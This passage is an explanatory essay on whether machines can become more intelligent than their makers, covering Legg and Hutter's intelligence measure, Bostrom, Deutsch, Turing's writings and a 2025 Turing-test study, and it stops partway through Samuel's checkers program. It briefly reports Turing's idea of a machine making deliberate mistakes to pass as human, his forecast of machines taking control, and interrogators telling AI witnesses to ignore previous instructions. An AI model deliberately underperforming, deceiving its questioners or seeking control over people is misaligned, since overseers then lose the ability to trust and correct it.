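# Can a Machine Become More Intelligent Than Its Human Makers? The Classic Arguments and Their Limits

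## What would it mean for a machine to be more intelligent than its makers?

The debate over whether a machine could become more intelligent than its makers began before anyone had built an electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that a mechanical computer, which then existed only as a design, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A century later, several founders of computing disagreed. The mathematician Alan Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and his fellow mathematician John von Neumann worked out how one machine could build a more complicated one. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, with each generation surpassing the last. The philosophers John Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle argued, each on different grounds, that no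 program could have everything a human mind has. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was less concerned with what machines could do than with which decisions people should keep for themselves.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether a machine can outperform its makers, whether that would make it more intelligent than they are, and whether people should then hand it decisions they now make themselves. Answering yes to the first doesn't answer the other two. A pocket calculator is better than its designers at long division, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent than they are or that it should make decisions for people.

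### Programs, universal machines and learning

A program is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. Early calculating machines each had a fixed job. In 1936, Turing showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can carry out any procedure that someone can write as exact rules, provided it has a description of the procedure and enough time and memory. Every phone and laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

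Programmers do not have to write every instruction that matters. Suppose a chess program needs to know how much a rook is worth. Its programmer can type in "five pawns", or the program can start from an arbitrary number, play thousands of games and adjust the number after each result. In the second case the programmer writes the rule for adjusting the number, and the value comes from the games. Learning, in this sense, is a change in a machine's behaviour that is caused by data or results and that its makers did not write out step by step. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by such a process. The large language models now in use, which produce text, contain billions of these numbers or more.

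The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence depends on the idea of description length. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which is enormous but has a small K because a tiny program can produce it by printing "0" over and over. A long record of coin flips, however, almost never has a program much shorter than itself.

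K depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. A translator from one language to another is a program of fixed length, and adding it to the front of any program in the first language lets the pair run in the second. Changing the language therefore changes K by at most the length of a translator, however big the object is.

### Which maker?

"Maker" can mean one programmer, a team, or humanity as a whole, if one counts everyone whose knowledge went into the machine. A machine can be more intelligent than one of these makers but not another. For example, a program might translate among forty languages as well as a decent professional. If its lead programmer speaks two of them and the team of thirty speaks perhaps a dozen, the program outperforms both. It does not outperform humanity, because for nearly every pair of languages someone translates better.

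IBM's computer Deep Blue played chess better than its own engineers long before it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. None of those engineers played at anything like Kasparov's level, and surpassing programmers is a low bar when they are not experts at the task. Surpassing "humanity" can mean outperforming the best single person at each task, or outperforming all people working together, with their libraries and laboratories. A machine might do better physics than any living physicist and still discover less than all of them combined.

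The range of work compared matters as much as the choice of people. A machine surpasses its maker on a task if it does one kind of work better than the people compared. It surpasses them across the board if it does at least as well on every kind of intellectual work, and better on some. The translating program surpasses its lead programmer at translation but not across the board, because it cannot repair its own code or run a meeting.

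### Many dimensions or one scale

Nearly all the interesting cases lie between those two, where a machine is far ahead of people at some things and far behind at others. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discussed such machines in his early 1960s essay *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. He proposed that thinking is a continuum with many dimensions, on which people and machines occupy different positions, and compared it with transport. Jets, ships and jeeps all move people and goods, but the jet is fastest, the ship carries the most, and the jeep can go where there are no roads. Which vehicle is best depends on what has to be moved and where.

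Von Neumann made a similar point about computers in lectures he gave in 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He argued that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without naming its milieu, the surroundings and problems it has to cope with. Humans are well suited to survival on the earth's surface, for example, but it makes no sense to ask how well they would survive on the ocean floor. In computing, engineers knew roughly how to build a machine for mathematical analysis because its problems resemble one another in ways that matter to a designer, such as how many multiplications they need and how often each multiplication requires access to memory. No one had found such uniformity in number theory, and von Neumann thought engineers had very little idea what a good machine for translation would look like.

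If Armer and von Neumann are right, "more intelligent than its makers" has a clear meaning only when the machine is ahead on every dimension, or when someone has specified the milieu. Otherwise, we can only list the dimensions on which each is ahead. That seems correct, but it doesn't help much with a machine that leads on ninety-nine dimensions and trails on one. People do make overall judgements of intelligence, about each other and about animals, and it is reasonable to ask whether those judgements have any basis. Weizenbaum thought the idea of a single scale was a mistake, while Legg and Hutter tried to build one.

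### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter began with definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts, and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal, or a person pressing keys. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a player who learns will notice and change the guess. Rewards take the place of instructions, as treats do in training a dog, so the same test can apply to agents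 that understand no language.

The measure itself is one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent under test, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ is one of those environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
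- K(μ) is the description length of μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that μ receives. Each extra bit of description halves the weight.
- Σ is the instruction to add up all the weighted rewards.

Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this rule. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. The examiner marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

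The results look sensible in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns high reward in one fairly complicated environment and almost none elsewhere. A crude program that records which action earned reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher. Legg and Hutter did not commit to an answer about people. The human brain is specialised for what human senses deliver, and they wondered whether its score might be "not that high" compared with some learning algorithms. On this definition, whether a machine is more intelligent than its maker has a definite answer for any given machine and person, and the machine could score higher.

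No program can compute K for every object, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is "not straightforward". Any real test must use a finite sample of environments and estimated weights.

### How the weights decide the winner

An invented case shows how much hangs on those weights. A machine and a person go through three environments.

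| | Number puzzles | Negotiation | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Person's reward | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| First weights | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Second weights | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

With the first weights, the machine gets 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.1125 = 0.6125 and the person gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.0875 = 0.5875, so the machine is more intelligent. With the second weights, the machine gets 0.4375 and the person gets 0.6375, so the person is more intelligent. Their abilities are the same in both cases, but the description of the number puzzles has gone from one bit to two, and that of negotiation from two bits to one. If the machine had scored at least 0.8 at negotiation, the weights would not have mattered, because it would have matched or beaten the person on every task.

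Such a swap could come from the choice of programming language, because K depends on the language, or in the theory's terms on the reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs. A language with a built-in command for number puzzles makes them short to describe, and another language might do the same for bargaining. Weights are powers of two, so a difference of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a thousand, even though a few bits make little difference to the description length of a long string.

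Eight years after the original paper, Hutter helped to show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start from AIXI, an ideal agent that no one can build but that by construction has the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then describe an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. This environment is computable, so it belongs in the sum, and another reference machine can give it nearly all the weight. On that machine AIXI's score is as close to zero as one likes, while an agent that starts with a different action scores close to one. They also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which it scores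 very close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are unnatural, but there is no definition of "natural" that would rule them out. They describe one serious attempt, which ranked universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. An everyday programming language may well give a reasonable ranking most of the time, but the ranking would still depend partly on which language was chosen.

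*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. If that is right, the problem is more fundamental than the choice of reference machine, because simplicity would not justify extra weight on any machine.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents behave differently, then at some point they choose different actions after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Each agent therefore beats the other in some environment, even if it is a contrived one. By this unweighted standard, no machine could be more intelligent than a person, but a person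 couldn't be more intelligent than a beetle either. The comparison has to cover a narrower set of tasks, such as the intellectual work that people actually do, and people's purposes determine which tasks are included. This is more or less von Neumann's point about the milieu, now supported by a proof.

### Faster, more numerous, or different in kind

A score also doesn't show how one mind is ahead of another. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they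 far outperform any present system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do work that other animals cannot.

A machine that was only faster than its makers would beat them wherever time matters, which is often, but they could reach the same results given enough years. Bostrom argues that the speed advantage could be large because electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons. Whether a collective of machines would be more intelligent than its makers again depends on who counts as the maker. A thousand copies of a program, each no better than its programmer, might well outdo the programmer and the team, but humanity is also a collective, and a much bigger one. Only superior quality would make a machine more intelligent than its makers in the sense most people seem to have in mind.

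In some kinds of work, adding people helps much less than making one person faster. The guide's example is looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching together are only a little quicker than one. A participant in the discussion below the guide counted significant advances in science and technology, and reported that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. That participant blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The count is consistent with both explanations. On either one, humanity's collective ability is far less than the sum of its members' abilities, so a machine might overtake humanity sooner than one would expect from a head count.

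Bostrom adds that the three forms differ less in the long run, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) called this conclusion odd and questioned whether it holds for greatly speeded-up intelligence. His doubt seems fair. Bostrom's claim holds if enough ordinary thinking always leads to better thinking, but that is close to the point in dispute.

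### Deutsch's argument that no mind can be different in kind

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, denies that the third form could exist. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is a form of computation, that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate the computations of any other, and that human brains are universal in this way. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence could, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both.

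In *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length, Deutsch uses this against the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if human brains lack only speed or memory, computers will make up for it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If nothing could make up for what they lack, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as little better than an appeal to the supernatural. In Deutsch's view, people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that any other being can.

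The first half of the dilemma is the stronger, but it doesn't prove as much as Deutsch needs. A person with pencil and paper can carry out every step of any program. At one step a second, though, a billion steps take about thirty-two years, while an ordinary laptop takes about a second. According to one reply in the thread, limits this large amount to limits of kind, because they restrict the ideas a person can ever hold in mind. Another reply is that executing a computation differs from understanding it, since somebody could follow every rule without knowing what the result meant. If understanding arises anywhere in that case, it arises in the person and the paper together. Deutsch can answer that better hardware joined closely enough to a brain becomes part of the thinker. That may be true, but the makers who then keep up with their machine are people with added machinery, and without it,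 the people who started the project have still fallen behind.

The second half assumes too much, because another mind might understand an explanation that humans could not. But a participant in the same thread pointed out that if there were a thought no human could have, no human could name it as a counterexample.

Differences among people are also hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view that everyone is a universal explainer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer objected that many adults fail at quite simple tasks, let alone quantum computing. Deutsch answered that when so many people are affected, the cause must be software, meaning what they have learned, and not hardware. This answer protects his theory. But if software alone can create so wide a gap between two universal brains, a machine with better software might also be far ahead of its makers, even though they could in principle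 have run the same program.

Deutsch gives little weight to winning at a task. He argues that chess programs improved because their designers confined them ever more tightly to promising moves towards a fixed goal. He reserves the word "thinking" for creating new explanations, and expects a thinking machine to be able to lose interest in chess. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model would solve quantum gravity and explain why it had chosen that problem and how it reached the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. A machine that passed would be faster than its makers and have a better memory, but in Deutsch's view it would be a person like them, with the same rights and under the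 same laws.

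## What did Turing predict, and what did he give reasons for?

Turing expected much more of machines than he tried to prove. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and spent nearly half of the article answering nine objections. He had already discussed the subject in a London lecture in February 1947 and a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, and he returned to it in two BBC radio talks in 1951. *The Essential Turing*, edited by the philosopher Copeland (2004), collects all of these with commentary. Almost everything in them concerns whether a machine could match a human mind, and only a few sentences are about machines that would surpass one.

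### From universal machines to artificial brains

Turing's case starts from the universal machine, because one such computer can stand in for a great many other machines. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* gives the example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one click a second. A lever can hold the wheel still, and a lamp lights up in one of the positions. With three positions and two lever settings, a table of six entries is enough to predict the wheel's next position, so a computer that stores the table can give the same responses as the wheel. The same holds for any device that jumps between a finite number of definite states, even one with as many as the computer at Manchester University, which Turing estimated had about 2^165,000.

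In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk from May 1951 that Copeland reprints, Turing applied this to brains:

1. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate.
2. The human brain is a machine of this sort.
3. A computer with the right program would therefore behave like a brain.

He thought people could then fairly call the computer a brain. But he accepted that the second step was open to challenge, because the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out such calculations even in theory. He also accepted that nobody knew how to write the program. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write.

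If all three steps hold, they show that a computer can match a human brain, because a computer that imitates a brain does what the brain does. They don't rule out a computer that surpasses it, since an ordinary computer with enough storage could also imitate a calculating machine more intelligent than any person, if such a machine is possible. But universality gives no reason to think that it is possible, and this is the point in dispute.

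Turing could have used the speed of computers to argue for superiority. In 1950 he estimated that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. An imitation brain that kept this advantage would be what Bostrom later called a speed superintelligence. Turing treated the extra speed only as a "margin of safety" to make up for any speed the imitation lost.

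### The imitation game

A claim that a computer behaves like a brain needs a test. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to help, and that settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game for three players. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the article Turing has a man play against the machine, and Copeland concludes that the machine has to pass as a human being, not specifically as a woman.

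The messages are typed, so looks and voice don't count, but the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the questions cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error at that point, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

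Copeland points out that Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition, though many people have taken it as one. Passing might be enough to show thought without being necessary for it, and Turing allowed that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised a different objection. They imagined a machine that stores a table with a suitable reply for every course the conversation could take. It would pass by looking up the answers, and few people would say that it was thinking. Copeland replies that no real computer could store or search such a table, so the example defeats the game as a definition but not as a practical test. That answers the table example, but a more feasible shortcut might still fool an interrogator.

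### A machine that goes to school

Turing thought that a program able to play the game well would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if they never threw anything away. (Sixty thousand digits a day for fifty years comes to about 1.1 billion.) He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating the program.

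He had already been moving towards this idea in the 1947 lecture, where he imagined a machine that could alter its own instructions beyond recognition and still do useful work. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a teacher but "added much more by his own work", and felt that people would have to call such a machine intelligent. The 1948 report described networks of simple units with random connections. Each unit receives two signals, each 0 or 1, and sends out 0 only if both are 1. A trainer organises the network by switching some connections on and others off. Turing suggested that an infant's cortex starts out similarly unorganised. Copeland reports that Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy's essay" and that Turing never published it.

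In 1950, Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. Experimenters would build a child machine, try to teach it, then change the design and see whether the next one learned better. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. He thought rewards and punishments alone would not be enough, because each conveys so little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding it. So the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language.

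*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the other 1951 talk in Copeland's collection, gives the most detailed account of how such a machine might work. The machine would keep a memory, a chronological list of everything said to it or by it and every move it had made in games such as chess and Go. It would also keep what Turing called indexes of experience. One might list words alphabetically with the times they had occurred, and another might list patterns of stones on part of a Go board. When the machine had to choose, it would look up features of its present situation in the indexes, find what it had done in similar situations, and check how well that had turned out. If the indexes led to different choices, it could at first go with the majority. Later it might work out a better rule by examining its own record.

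This scheme needs a way to mark outcomes as good or bad, so Turing proposed giving the teacher two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time, the machine would learn to treat other things as good or bad because they had so often gone with one of the keys. Signs of anger from the teacher, for instance, might eventually make the pain key unnecessary.

Turing also wanted a tape of random 0s and 1s to settle some of the machine's choices. An experimenter could fake parts of the tape to steer the machine's development. If fixing ten choices produced an especially able machine, about one in 1,024 machines with unaltered tapes would make the same ten choices by chance and develop at least as far.

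In the 1950 article, Turing had defended randomness as a method of search. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, either by counting up from 51 or by picking numbers at random. Only 81 works, so this example favours counting, which reaches 81 on the thirty-first try, while random picking takes about 149 tries on average. Random search does better when there are many solutions but counting might begin in a long stretch without any. Turing thought the search for behaviour that would satisfy a teacher was probably like this.

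In his 1951 talk, Turing adds a rule against cheating. A schoolmaster would teach the machine without knowing in detail how it worked. The mechanic who built it could keep it running, and could return it to an earlier state if it seemed faulty, but could take no part in the teaching. Otherwise, the mechanic might choose experiences that assembled a structure planned in advance, which Turing considered almost as bad as hiding a person inside the machine. Separating the roles would prevent the mechanic from putting in the machine's later abilities one by one. But the schoolmaster teaches things that people already know, and Turing doesn't explain how the machine would overtake its teacher.

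Part of this plan has worked. Large language models get most of their abilities from training, and the engineers who train them often can't say what is happening inside them, as Turing expected of the machine's teachers. But he wrongly assumed that the machine would need about as much schooling as a child. These models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Minds as atomic piles

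Turing came closest to explaining how a machine might add to what it had learned when he compared minds to atomic piles, as early nuclear reactors were called. A neutron that enters a pile can split an atom and release more neutrons, which may split further atoms. If the pile is smaller than a critical size, the disturbance dies away. In a larger pile it keeps growing. In replying to Lovelace, Turing suggested that ideas might behave the same way. A sub-critical mind produces, on average, less than one new idea for each idea presented to it. A super-critical mind may respond with a whole theory, made up of ideas that prompted other ideas.

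A modest difference between two minds could make an enormous difference to what they produce if they fall on opposite sides of the dividing line. To take invented numbers, if each idea prompts 0.8 further ideas on average, one idea from outside leads to five in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...). If each prompts 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 ideas, and the total has no limit.

Turing believed that most human minds were sub-critical, that a "smallish proportion" were super-critical, and that animal minds were definitely sub-critical. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical but did not answer. He said the comparison was not a convincing argument but one of several "recitations tending to produce belief". A super-critical machine would be like the more inventive humans, but the comparison gives no reason to think it would surpass them.

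The comparison also counts ideas regardless of their quality. In *A Heretical Theory*, Turing noted a similar problem with a machine that produces every possible statement. It would eventually produce every true one, but its verdicts would be worthless because about as many would be false as true.

### The claim that machines would outstrip people

Near the end of the same talk, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". His reasons were that machines would not die and that they could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. He concluded that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

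Butler's 1872 novel describes a country whose people destroyed most of their modern machinery to prevent machines from taking control. One of their scholars had persuaded them that machines were developing much faster than living things and would eventually make humans their servants. Turing mentions the book but does not repeat any of its reasoning.

Turing's own two reasons give the claim only limited support. A machine that never died could go on learning after any human rival was dead, which is a real advantage over one person. But humanity outlives its members and passes on much of what they learn through teaching and books. Living longer also doesn't help a learner who has stopped improving. People have been sharpening their wits in conversation for thousands of years, so machines would need to get more out of it than people do, perhaps by talking faster or forgetting less. Turing could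 have argued this from the thousandfold difference in speed that he had mentioned a year earlier, but he did not make the connection.

The step from outstripping people to taking control also needs support, because greater intelligence does not by itself give machines power over people. People would have to hand over their decisions, or the machines would have to be able to take them. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing considered that people might keep more intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. He was also more cautious there about timing. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man. About the danger of machines surpassing people, he said only that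 if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. This outer limit doesn't contradict the other talk, but in neither talk did he estimate how long it would take to get from a machine that matches people to one that surpasses them.

Copeland calls these images of the future "comic-strip stuff", while crediting Turing with seeing the potential of computers when the only ones in existence were tiny. The criticism seems a little harsh, since a claim can turn out to be true even if its author argued for it badly. Turing did, though, put his effort into arguing that machines deserved equal treatment and could match people. In his 1947 lecture, he asked for "fair play" for machines and pointed out that no human adds very much to the body of knowledge, so people should not demand more of a machine. He also defended equal treatment when he replied to the mathematical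 objection that human mathematicians make mistakes too. In *A Heretical Theory*, his main contention was that a machine's output could deserve about as much attention as that of a human mind. Even at the end of the 1950 article, he hoped that machines would "compete" with people in all purely intellectual fields.

### The forecast for the year 2000

Turing made one checkable prediction about parity. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with storage of about a billion binary digits to play the imitation game well. An average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would fool the interrogator at least three times in ten. Copeland notes that some commentators have reversed the numbers and reported a forecast of 70 per cent success for the machine. When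 the mathematician Max Newman asked Turing in a 1952 broadcast about a match with no questions barred, Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance.

Turing's prediction for 2000 failed. At the January 2000 Loebner Prize contest, an annual competition based on his game, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. The judges met the contestants one at a time, which Copeland thinks is unfair to machines because judges who are determined not to be fooled will call too many contestants computers. In Turing's three-player version, the interrogator questions two contestants and knows that exactly one is human.

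In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-player version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. Two of the systems were language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The researchers tested both with minimal instructions and with a persona, which told the model to write like an introverted nineteen-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. They also tested the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot that Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, and expected these two to do worse. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

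| System | Fooled students | Fooled online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Someone guessing at random would be wrong half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona fooled interrogators significantly more often than that in both groups, so they picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. That is well above Turing's mark of 30 per cent. Even without the persona, both newer models passed that mark overall, though neither did with the students. Turing's forecast came true, but up to twenty-five years late, and he badly underestimated the storage needed. The version of LLaMa in the test has 405 billion adjustable numbers,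 which even at one bit each would take up about four hundred times the space he allowed.

ELIZA, a program that does no learning, came within seven points of the 30 per cent mark, which suggests that the mark was rather low. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic, not because it seemed intelligent. The test also falls well short of the match that Newman had in mind. The median game had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes, and the interrogators were not experts. Interrogators who said something strange, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were the most accurate, so more practised interrogators might do better.

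### Why passing as human cannot show superiority

GPT-4.5 surpassed the human participants only at seeming human to a stranger in a short typed conversation. Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their choices, they cited style and the flow of the conversation far more often than knowledge.

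Greater ability can even count against a player. The model had instructions to adopt a persona without extensive knowledge of the world, not to pretend to have such knowledge, and to keep most replies under five words. One of the interrogators' most reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness did not know something any AI should know.

Suppose a machine could solve mathematical problems that no living mathematician can. If it solved one for the interrogator, it would lose the game. If it pretended to be stuck, it might win, but its answers would look like those of a machine that really was stuck. A machine that wins could therefore be more intelligent than its human rival, equally intelligent, or less intelligent in ways that nobody thought to ask about. Showing that a machine is better than people at some kind of work requires a test that both take and that gives better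 answers a higher score.

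## Can a machine do more than it was told to do?

In the 1950s, a computer learned to beat its own programmer at checkers. This seems to contradict one of the oldest arguments about computers, that a machine can't do better than the people who program it because it does only what they tell it to do. Critics usually trace the argument to Lovelace, although she claimed less.

### Lovelace's note and Turing's replies

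In 1843 Lovelace published an English translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, and added long notes of her own. In the last note she warned readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She saw it as a way to help people use what they already knew. But in an earlier note she suggested that it might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work with.

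Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but that her words did not rule one out. He then considered two stronger versions of her objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. His question raises the same doubt about people as about machines, but it doesn't show that either is original.

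Turing answered the claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated what to expect hastily or not at all. A critic could say that this proves only that Turing was careless. His better point was that people wrongly assume that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. If that were true, working out consequences would teach us nothing, but mathematicians spent two thousand years finding out what follows from Euclid's axioms, which fit on a page.

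Turing also thought that Lovelace's claim seemed strange given his child machine, whose teacher would often not know what was happening inside it. A machine that follows fixed rules and also changes its rules seems contradictory. Turing answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Presumably he meant that legislators can rewrite ordinary laws while the procedure for making laws stays the same.

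### Following instructions, foresight and ability

"A machine can only do what we tell it to do" might mean that the machine follows its program, that its makers can foresee what it will do, or that it can't be better at a task than they are. The first claim is true of every working computer, including one that runs a trained model, but it isn't a reason to believe either of the other two.

A simple program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Few people would guess that from reading the rule, and the obvious way to find out is to do all 111 steps. Longer programs can be much harder to predict, and there is no general shortcut. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether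 it will ever stop.

Whether a machine surprises its makers is poor evidence of whether it has surpassed them. A pocket calculator is better at long division than its designers, yet it never surprises them, because they could work out any of its answers by hand. A checkers program that picks its moves at random is unpredictable, but it loses to nearly every opponent.

### How Samuel's program learned checkers

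Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, provided the first serious comparison between a learning machine and its maker. He had a learning program running by 1955 and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He explained that no computer could examine every path through a game of checkers. Examining the roughly 10^40 choices of move would take 10^21 centuries, even at three choices every billionth of a second. His program normally looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending, up to a limit of twenty.

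It then scored each position it reached and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Suppose one move allows replies leading to scores of +15 and −20, while another allows replies leading to +3 and +7. The program chooses the second move because that move's worst outcome is +3.

The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a number that measures one feature of the position, such as how freely each side can move, and each w is that feature's weight. The program added a separate term for the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time.

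The program learned by comparing the score it had given a position directly with a later score, which came from looking further ahead once play had moved on. Samuel reasoned that a score matters less the further ahead the program looks, so the later score was the better guide. If a position scored +4 directly, with +6 from mobility and −2 from control of the centre, and the later score was +10, then the direct score was too low, and mobility should have had more weight and control of the centre less. The program kept a running record of such errors for each feature and used it to set the weights. When a feature repeatedly showed the weakest connection with the errors, the program replaced it with one from the reserve list.

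Much of this happened in self-play between two versions Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha's weights changed as it played, while Beta's stayed fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost about three games, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck.

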